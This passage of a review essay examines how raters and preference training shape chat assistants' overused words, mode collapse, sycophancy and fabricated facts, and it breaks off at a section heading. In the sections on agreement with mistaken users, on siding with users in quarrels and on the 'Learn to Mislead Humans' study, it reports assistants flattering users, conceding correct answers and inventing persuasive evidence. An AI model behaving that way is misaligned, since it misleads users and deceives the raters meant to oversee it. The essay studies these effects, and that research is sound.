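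Juzek and Ward do not settle why raters might like these words. People skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, slower reading might help. Raters also tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chat assistants arrived, so the models may be speeding up an ordinary change in the language. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in the raters' dialects of English, but follow-up work has not confirmed this. Most of the criticism of "delve" has come from the Global North. Raters and irritated users may be different people with different ideas of good English, in which case neither group has overlooked anything.

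### Text that is easy to predict

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a broader preference. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and his co-authors call the corresponding tendency in raters typicality bias, a preference for text that is familiar and predictable. They express it by adding a term to the score:

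r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π₀(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is how well the response does its task, π₀(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to it, and α is the strength of the bias. The base model learned from a very large amount of text, so its probabilities measure how typical a response is.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable response tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Being one standard deviation more predictable multiplied a response's odds of having the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47, which raises an even chance to about 59 per cent.

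This effect is larger than the one in the experiment on abstracts and statistically far more secure, but it is less clearly a bias. Two responses can be equally correct while one is muddled, poorly organised or off the point, and a rater who marks that one down has seen a real fault. Muddled text is also hard to predict. Because predictability was the only predictor in the fitted formula, α includes the effect of any virtue that tends to accompany predictable writing. To isolate the bias, someone would have to rewrite the same answer in more and less familiar words and have people rate both versions.

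The formula also shows what such a bias would do in training. At the optimum derived earlier, the bias adds (α/β) · ln π₀ to the logarithm of a response's probability, where β is again the KL coefficient. Among responses that are equally good,

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

If γ is 2, a response that was three times as likely as another in the base model becomes nine times as likely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bias acts as a tiebreaker and pushes the assistant towards the base model's most typical answers. The result is mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few similar ones. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time.

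The estimate of α cannot be used directly in this formula, because the researchers measured predictability as an average per token (a word or part of one), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response. Used directly, with β at 0.05 and α at 0.57, it would give a γ of 12.4, and the ratio of 3 to 1 would grow to more than 800,000 to 1. After adjusting for length, γ is about 1.11 for two answers of 100 tokens each, and 3 to 1 becomes 3.4 to 1. A gap of one standard deviation in average predictability would still have a large effect, because training would turn the raters' odds of 1.42 into odds of over a thousand. On these estimates, the bias could push an assistant towards conventional answers in general, but it would hardly affect the choice between two openings that the base model used about equally often.

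Models also lose variety at stages other than preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by a 70-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 family at different stages of training. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. With an ordinary request for one poem, the score was 20.8 per cent after training on example answers and 10.8 per cent after preference training with DPO. More than half of the variety was gone before preference training, which then removed about half of what was left.

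*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed short stories from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the same training stages, and measured how surprising each stage's stories were to the other family's base model. After training on example answers, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2 per cent less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24.9 per cent less. After DPO, a form of preference training, the figures were 7.0 and 24.0 per cent, so preference training had not made the stories any more predictable to the other family's base model. But the DPO stories were more predictable than the earlier ones to each family's own fully trained model, even after adjusting for how predictable the same text was to the base model. Much of this difference came from a general chatbot style that was also predictable to the other family's trained model, but some of it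 was specific to the family. Typicality bias predicts a move towards text that any base model would rate as likely. In these two families, preference training seems instead to have moved the writing towards a house style, which is closer to what users complain about.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also used the models as raters. Training that teaches a model to write predictably might also teach it to reward predictable writing, and developers who replace human raters with models would then strengthen the bias. The researchers had the model from each training stage compare 200 pairs of stories by the other model family and recorded the probability it gave each story. When they asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. Because they used only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out an increase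 of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

That result concerns what training adds, and a base model may already favour predictable text. OLMo-2's base model favoured it slightly, while Zephyr's did not. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which model judges gave higher scores than human raters did to text that the models could easily predict. In their own tests, when they asked which story was "more creative" instead of "better", every trained model failed a basic check of whether it could tell a story from the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. A developer who asks a small model to reward originality may therefore get ratings that have little to do with it.

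Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no new training or raters. The user asks for several responses together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They reason that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while the most typical answer to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set. People rated pairs of jokes for variety, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes from separate requests averaged 1.83, those from a plain request for five averaged 2.93, and those from the request with probabilities averaged 3.01. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

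For jokes, then, most of the gain came from asking for five, and the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) includes a similar comparison on simple questions with many valid answers, and neither kind of request was consistently better. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities when asked simply to list answers and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better when asked for probabilities.

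The model can still tell the other jokes when asked for a list, so preference training has not erased them. This does little to explain why the model stopped telling them, because asking for a list would help whether the cause was the raters' taste or the example answers. It also does little for someone who wants one good answer to a question every morning and is tired of how the answers begin.

Training can also restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same prompt match. Before further training, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those from human survey respondents. On programming problems, some models were more varied than human programmers. Training on enough human answers brought both the repetitive and the overly varied models close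 to the human level. The method needs many answers from the people whose variety the developer wants to match, and it is not obvious who those people should be for a chat assistant's openings.

The psychological explanation for typicality bias is hard to reconcile with users' complaints. If people like what they have seen before, regular users should like "Great question!" more each time they see it. HelpSteer data cannot settle this, because the base model's probability reflects how common a wording is in text generally, not how often a rater has seen it from the same assistant. People can like conventional prose and still tire of a particular conventional phrase. An experiment on exposure would have to vary how often each rater had seen a phrase and keep everything else the same.

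### Agreement with a mistaken user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied five assistants, all long since replaced, including Claude 2 and GPT-4. All five adjusted their answers to suit the user. They praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98 per cent of the time when a user questioned a correct answer.

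To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the user's stated or implied beliefs. They then fitted a formula to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Its predictions were correct for 71.3 per cent of pairs not used to fit it, which made it about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

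Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which response was chosen. Its exact rank changed when the researchers left out parts of the data or some of the other features, but it stayed near the top. Its influence was modest, because no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

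These workers were rating answers to their own prompts, so their choices cannot show whether they liked the agreement or judged the response correct. Often it would have been correct, and agreeing with a user who is right is not a flaw. The formula is meant to hold truthfulness constant, but it relies on GPT-4 to judge what is true.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, such as that the sun is yellow when seen from space, and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they prepared one answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers without internet access then judged each pair. These workers had not stated the misconception themselves, so they had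 no personal reason to want agreement.

The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The answers didn't flatter the workers, so their mistakes look like failures to see that an answer was false, and a search engine would probably have prevented many of them. The test is imperfect because, as the researchers concede, some of the misconceptions may be true. One they class as hard is that recording lectures lowers attendance, which a sensible person might believe.

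In the same comparison, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction, such as "that doesn't seem right", in 95 per cent of cases. That figure probably reflects low scores for unhelpful one-line answers as well as high scores for agreement. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher much less often, though still 45 per cent of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

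In a further test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, that answer was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have picked a sycophantic answer from the same set only about 25 per cent of the time, so for roughly half of these misconceptions the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

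The same reward model picked fewer sycophantic answers when the researchers began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for honesty and the assistant promised it. The exchange contained no facts, so the reward model must already have had some ability to recognise the false answers. Part of the problem was that it hadn't given this enough weight. Changing a model rater's instructions can therefore achieve part of what giving it a search engine would, though the same may not be true of human raters.

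Raters' preferences cannot fully explain these assistants' sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when Anthropic began its reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier training contributed. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to tailor its feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to choose among 32 answers from an earlier Claude, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. They point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during training, and this one did not.

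### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Unlike a misconception, a quarrel with a friend usually has no right answer that a rater could look up, and the person asking for advice has a strong interest in the verdict. Cheng and colleagues studied such cases in a 2026 paper in *Science*. According to a review by Wu and colleagues, they compared 11 models with people and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. They preregistered the experiments, filing their plans before collecting the data. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. This is a relative figure, so if people had approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would have approved of about 60.

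Advice that took the participants' side made them more certain they had been right and less willing to accept responsibility or repair the relationship. The same participants rated the validating assistants higher on preference and trust. Training on those ratings would therefore reward advice that made reconciliation less likely.

Of the experiments on agreement, this one comes closest to showing that people notice the trait and like it. A person will almost certainly notice when an assistant takes her side. But like the rater of the bakery compliment, she doesn't know how readily it sides with other people, so she may mistake its approval for an independent judgement. She also rates the advice before experiencing its consequences.

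The researchers could change the design to help show whether people value the support for its own sake. They could tell half the participants how often the assistant sides with whoever is asking, or show them its equally supportive reply to the other party in the quarrel, and see whether the ratings fall.

The higher ratings don't necessarily mean that people like everything that makes an assistant seem friendly or human. Wu and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky in which readers preferred less human-like text in many settings. The review summarises a 2026 experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also agreed with false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad.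 A rater could notice and like the kind tone in every response without knowing enough to catch the errors. The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the errors too.

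## Experiments on whether raters catch fabricated facts

A rater can catch a fabricated fact in a single response by checking it against an outside source, whereas she needs many responses to recognise a catchphrase or a habit of flattery. To check a fact, she needs a source, such as a search engine, and the time and inclination to use it. Researchers have tested raters who had some of these but not others, so their results give some idea of which is usually missing.

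### What a check involves

To check the invented paper on sleep and memory, the rater first searches for its title in quotation marks, which takes perhaps 20 seconds. If the paper exists, it will usually come up and she can stop. If nothing comes up, the assistant may have garbled the title of a real paper, so she searches for the two surnames together with the subject, which takes about a minute. She then reads through that year's contents on the journal's website, which takes another minute or two. After about three minutes she can be fairly confident that the paper does not exist. These times are rough estimates, but an invented reference will generally take longer to check than a real one, because it is harder to show that a paper doesn't exist than that it does.

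If the paper exists, the rater still does not know whether it supports the sentence that cites it. She may be able to tell from the abstract in a minute. Otherwise she has to find the relevant passage in the full text, which may be behind a paywall.

A wrong figure takes more work to catch in a long answer, because the rater doesn't know which figure to suspect. Suppose a 400-word answer makes ten checkable claims and one is wrong. For each claim, she has to find a reliable source, make sure it refers to the same year, place and unit, and compare the numbers. At two minutes per claim, checking the answer takes 20 minutes and checking a pair of such answers takes 40. If she has time to check only one claim in the faulty answer, she has a one in ten chance of picking the false one.

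A hasty check can also seem to confirm a mistake. Anthropic's election example includes the mistaken claim of 270 electors. A rater who looked it up would find plenty of pages containing both "270" and "electors", because a candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win.

### A search engine and three minutes

The crowd-workers who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues had no internet access, but raters with a search engine do not necessarily use it.

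For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models of the time wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written texts from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

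Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. The people giving the scores may not have minded factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. The regression can't fully separate these explanations, because it relied on the first group to identify which texts contained errors. If that group missed many errors, the estimated weight for factual errors describes only the easiest ones to spot.

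Another experiment suggests that crowdworkers miss most factual errors. The researchers generated 1,500 new responses, using hidden instructions to make some cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused to answer.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
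|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary responses and a tenth of those in assertive ones. The researchers' percentages appear to rest on 50 to 60 responses for each style, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent could be chance. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers on assertive responses is far too wide to explain that way. Part of that gap may arise because Hosking and colleagues took the majority view of the several workers who judged each response, so an error that only one worker spotted would not be counted.

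These workers were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both responses and judge each for seven kinds of error. By the estimates above, three minutes is about enough to check one invented reference, with no time left to read the responses. The workers who gave only an overall score earned half as much per pair, which implies that they spent less than a minute and a half on each.

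The workers had no time to check facts and seem to have relied on impressions. To test their attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. They apparently assumed that a bad response also had bad facts. Assertive writing could have the opposite effect and make doubtful facts seem sound.

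One result suggests that raters care about errors once they look for them. The workers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every type of error, their scores followed the marked errors more closely than the separate group's scores did. This may be partly because people who have just marked a factual mistake feel obliged to lower the score to appear consistent. Either way, a developer could give errors more influence by asking raters about them before asking for a preference.

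Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, compared crowdworkers' and GPT-4's judgments of how many factual errors each of 100 answers contained. Falcon, an open model of the time, had written the answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The researchers then reduced each count to whether the answer contained any error.

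The crowdworkers and GPT-4 agreed on 61 of the 100 answers, which is not much better than chance. The researchers had chosen Falcon because GPT-4 found errors in about half its answers, so someone answering at random would have agreed with GPT-4 about half the time. The researchers then checked 30 of the 39 disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77 per cent of them (standard error 7.8 percentage points). If the other nine went the same way, the crowdworkers judged at most 70 answers correctly and GPT-4 at most 91. The true figures may be lower, because the two may sometimes have agreed on a wrong verdict.

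The GPT-4 prompt that Mitchell and colleagues published included the response and an instruction to be critical, but no search results. So GPT-4's advantage probably came from recalling more facts than the workers and from giving every sentence the same attention. This should help with popular science, but memory is unreliable for checking whether an obscure paper exists. A grader with search would be better able to check this, and developers have begun to train with such graders.

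*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent contest, in which teams built programs to detect false or invented content in answers to Arabic questions. The answers came from several models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each program had to run on an open model of at most 13 billion parameters, without search. The best reached an AUC of 0.77, which means it would rate an answer containing a hallucination as more suspicious than a sound one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

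The questions were hard, since one of the two datasets kept only those that consistently led models to hallucinate, and a larger model might have done better. Still, a developer who replaces paid raters with a small model that cannot look things up should not expect it to catch most fabricated facts.

### Raters with the source in front of them

When the task is to summarise a document, the rater already has everything she needs, but she can still miss inventions.

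Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-examined 500 summaries from DeFacto, an earlier dataset in which people had compared summaries with their source texts. The original annotators had labelled all 500 as consistent with the source. The researchers had a language model list possible errors in each summary, telling it to list too many rather than too few, and checked every suggestion against the text. They found at least one inconsistency in 128 summaries, discarded another 88 because they could not decide, and accepted the remaining 284 as consistent.

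A typical inconsistency is small. In the paper's opening example, the source gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39, while the summary gives both as 39. A search engine would not have helped an annotator who missed this, because both ages were in the source.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also applied a strict standard. They counted any information that the source did not contain, even if it was true, so the 128 summaries do not all contain falsehoods. Elsewhere in the dataset, for example, they objected to a summary that supplied a politician's first name. An annotator who knew the name might have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, the models that the researchers tested often accepted correct information that was missing from the source, apparently because it matched what they had learned in training.

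Comparing two texts line by line is difficult even for a patient reader, so it would be unfair to blame all of this on carelessness. When asked to find the inconsistencies, the best of four large models achieved an F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines the share of real errors that a model finds with the share of its reported errors that are real, and a perfect score is 1. Models don't get bored or rush, yet even the best one missed errors or reported false ones.

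The effect of limited time is easier to isolate when raters have a reason to be careful. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people hired through the freelance website Upwork judged answers to questions about a long passage. For each question, they saw the passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The raters used the full three minutes but still judged about four in ten answers wrongly, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing.

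Those figures are for answers from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned only from examples. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning against two reward models. One predicted people's judgements of arguments like these, and the other was trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two assistants' answers. After this training, the model's answers were barely more accurate, but raters accepted more of the wrong ones.

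| Task and reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage, reward for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a passage, reward from general votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests of their own.

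The model invented evidence even before reinforcement learning, but Wen and colleagues report that this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, raters found the evidence it invented more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing.

The training behind these results may have been faulty, which would weaken otherwise strong evidence that preference training teaches models to fabricate more persuasively. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the procedure unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments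 and found no evidence for the original claims. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

So the "after" column is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary preference training. The "before" column is more reliable, because bugs in the reinforcement learning could not affect how raters judged a model that had not yet been through it. The critique therefore doesn't undermine the finding that raters had difficulty judging a long passage within three minutes. That difficulty also matters for training, because fabrications that raters can't tell from sound arguments will persist.

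### Citations that people can open

Assistants that search the web attach links to their answers. This should make invented sources rarer, because the assistant can cite a page it has just retrieved. It also lets the rater check a source with one click, though the linked page may not support the sentence beside it.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied how people respond to such answers. For seven weeks in the spring of 2025, they ran a website where anyone could ask a question, read answers from two anonymous assistants with web access, and vote for the better one. They collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,600 votes on 13 models. Voters had written their own questions, so they knew what they wanted and had some reason to want a true answer.

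To see what influenced the votes, the researchers added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for the differences between the two answers. People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. The researchers then had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims, compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to, and label the citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it.

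The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations had nearly as large an effect as supporting ones. Each unit of the normalised difference between two answers multiplied the odds of winning the vote by 1.34 for supporting citations and 1.31 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

People probably count links without opening them. Other evidence from the same votes fits this, as people were somewhat more likely to favour answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and less likely to favour those that cited Wikipedia. Readers can see how many links an answer has, and often where they lead, without leaving the page, but they have to open and read a source to find out whether it supports the claim.

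The analysis is correlational. Longer answers make more claims and therefore tend to have more citations of every kind, so some of the apparent reward for irrelevant citations may be a reward for length or thoroughness. The label "irrelevant" also covered a range of faults. Some of these citations had a made-up connection to the claim, others led to a page on a related subject, and others led to a page from which the assistant had inferred slightly too much. A user who opened the last kind might reasonably have been satisfied. A model assigned the labels, so some of them will be wrong.

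Even so, if people often checked citations and marked answers down for what they found, supporting citations should have helped an answer clearly more than irrelevant ones. Anthropic's early workers had likewise rewarded dead links.

Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental with and without search. They ran the comparison on the general version of the website, where users did not expect searches, and hid the citations. Of 544 comparisons, the version with search won 143, the version without it won 156, and the rest were ties. On questions that asked for a fact, however, users preferred the version with search, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012).

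This may be evidence that people can recognise a better-informed answer even without links. The researchers say this is because answers based on a search usually contain more exact figures, dates and names. But readers can see that an answer is exact without knowing whether it is right, and a model without search can invent an exact date. If people vote for precision itself, training on their votes would reward invented details along with real ones.

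Neither this comparison nor the Arabic contest measures how often assistants fabricate facts in everyday use. The votes record which answer people preferred, not which statements were false. The contest chose some of its questions because models get them wrong, so a rate based on it would be too high for ordinary conversation. To measure the effect of search, someone would have to ask a current assistant the same everyday questions with search on and off, and check every claim in the answers. They would need to count sources that do not exist separately from real sources that do not support the claim, because search could reduce the first number while leaving the second high.

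### Guessing as the origin of fabrication

Raters' failure to catch invented facts can explain why training doesn't remove them, but not where they come from. Kalai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that does not depend on raters. They argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the statistics of ordinary training produce false statements, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward models for guessing.

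"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year.

A simplified version of the statistical argument uses birthdays. Suppose a model learns from a large collection of true sentences, many of which give someone's date of birth. It then has to continue a sentence about the birthday of a person whose birthday was not in the collection. It has learned that a date comes next, but the person's name doesn't indicate which one, so the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over all 365 days. If the model writes by drawing from these probabilities, it will state a date that is wrong 364 times out of 365. It makes this error even though every sentence it learned from was true and it learned to predict them as well as anyone could.

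Kalai and colleagues show that the objectives used to train language models would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. Their analysis does not depend on the type of network or on predicting one word at a time, and they apply it to models that reason at length or use search. Search can supply a birthday the model doesn't know if some page gives it, but the assistant still has to respond when the search finds nothing.

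*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that could appear in the kind of documents the model was trained on, with no separate notion of truth. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The definition suits references better than most facts, because a rater who looks for a paper in a journal's index is also checking whether it appears in a body of documents.

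The way developers score their models also encourages guessing. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses every unknown birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so it will score slightly higher than a model that says "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had a better than even chance of being right.

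Raters may apply much the same scoring without intending to. In the regression by Hosking and colleagues, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error. Their crowdworkers caught at most 9 per cent of the factual errors in assertive responses. If a rater has a 9 per cent chance of noticing a false statement, a guess that is certain to be wrong receives, on average, only 9 per cent of the penalty for a noticed falsehood. A refusal would then score better only if a noticed falsehood lowered the score at least 11 times as much as a refusal did, and in the regression it lowered the score less than a refusal did. A refusal is not quite the same as an honest "I don't know", but the cautious responses in the same experiment, which were meant to sound unsure of the subject, also received the lowest ratings.

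So rating by people who can't tell a guess from knowledge may be one of the tests that reward guessing. This makes the two explanations harder to separate, but they still lead to different predictions about what would reduce fabrication.

A developer could first check whether the base model invents about the same share of its references as the finished assistant. If so, that supports the statistical explanation of where the habit came from. But the habit could still have survived either because raters missed it or because the developer kept rewarding guesses on other tests.

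To find out whether fabrication persists mainly because raters miss it or because training rewards guessing, the developer could train four copies of the same base model. Two would learn from raters who had three minutes per pair of responses, and two from raters who had search results for every claim and time to read them. In each group, both copies would also train on the same questions with known answers, but only one would be penalized for wrong answers. If the main obstacle is that raters miss fabrications, the copies trained by better-informed raters should invent much less with or without the penalty. If the main obstacle is the reward for guessing, better-informed raters would make little difference unless wrong answers were also penalized. The two changes might also work only in combination, since a rater can reward an admission of ignorance more sensibly when she knows that the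 rival answer is false.

Outsiders could try a cheaper test on finished assistants by asking about facts that are equally rare in the training text but not equally easy to check. If the statistical explanation is right, the assistant should invent both kinds about equally often, but if raters' checking matters, it should invent fewer of the facts that a rater can look up quickly. Rare facts are usually hard to look up, so the questions would need careful matching. They could pair the title of an obscure dissertation, which a library catalogue lists, with the page number of a quotation, which a rater would need a copy of the book to check.

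## Counts of repeated phrasing across many responses

Researchers measure verbal tics by collecting many responses and counting repeated words, metaphors, sentence patterns and names of fictional characters. They have confirmed that assistants repeat themselves, though some of the best-known counts lack a fair comparison with people.

### From responses to a rate

Wu and colleagues propose two measures. Choose a pattern and collect N responses from one model, in one language and for one kind of task. Let Cᵢ be 1 if response i contains the pattern at least once, and 0 if it does not. The response incidence is

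I = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

For the second measure, readers judge each use in context. Let Aᵢ be 1 if they find at least one use in response i unnecessary or inappropriate, and 0 otherwise. The contextually unwarranted incidence is

U = (C₁A₁ + C₂A₂ + … + C_N A_N) / N

Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions from beginners in programming and opens 60 of the answers with "Great question!" The phrase's incidence is 60/200, or 30 per cent. Readers judge six of those 60 questions unusually perceptive and the other 54 compliments empty, so the incidence of unwarranted uses is 54/200, or 27 per cent. If human tutors used the phrase in 10 of 200 comparable answers, the assistant uses it six times as often.

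Counting can reveal a tic even when its cause is very hard to detect. In the earlier worked example, a slight preference among raters raised the share of responses containing a phrase from 1 to 6.5 per cent. Detecting that preference took about 1,700 comparisons, but a sample of 200 responses would usually reveal the increase, because the phrase would appear in about 2 of them at the old rate and 13 at the new one.

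Incidence also depends on length. If a phrase has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any 100 words, it will appear in 1 per cent of 100-word answers and about 6 per cent of 600-word answers. A new release that wrote longer answers would therefore seem to overuse the phrase more, even if its rate per word had not changed. Wu and colleagues want researchers to report length for this reason, and some researchers count uses per 10,000 words instead. The review also recommends finding suspicious phrases in one sample and counting them in another, because a phrase that ranks as the most overused among thousands will owe part of its lead to chance.

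### Many answers to one prompt

The simplest way to look for repetition is to give a model the same prompt many times. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave models each of 80 short prompts 100 times. For a preference-trained model, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in an average of 60 per cent of the responses to a prompt. About a quarter of the responses shared a 25-word sequence, roughly the length of a sentence.

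The researchers adjusted the sampling so that the base model and the preference-trained model used about the same overall variety of phrases. Even so, almost twice as many of the trained model's responses shared a ten-word sequence. The trained model repeated fixed passages in the same order, as if each response followed one outline, and varied the text between them. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and end of responses, where users also complain of stock phrases. Li and colleagues suggest that the fixed passages help a model to plan, because it can write a coherent long answer more easily if it can predict where the answer is going.

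Two answers can also express the same idea in different words. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Texts with very similar embeddings have a similarity score close to 1. The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to one request was above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

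These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues give only the similarity of randomly paired responses, 0.1 to 0.2, and they acknowledge in the current version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline. Two slogans for an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a short essay on oxygen.

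In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models by pairing answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61 per cent for all same-prompt pairs, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request in the same manner.

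Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers to a request for a metaphor about time, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparison in each of 2,150 original responses, 90.2 per cent used a river and 3.3 per cent used weaving. The responses were more repetitive than two equal groups would be, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would do so if asked the same question today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but set the results aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

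Some models' answers are too varied when compared with human answers. On the programming problems that Skobelev and colleagues used, the average similarity among a model's solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times that among human solutions, across four models before further training. A ratio below 1 means the model's solutions varied more than the human ones.

Repetition across responses to the same prompt also differs from what most regular users experience. A teacher whose thirty pupils all gave an assistant the same essay question would notice it at once, but someone who asks a different question every day would notice only the habits that carry over from one subject to another.

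### Elara, Elias and their replacements

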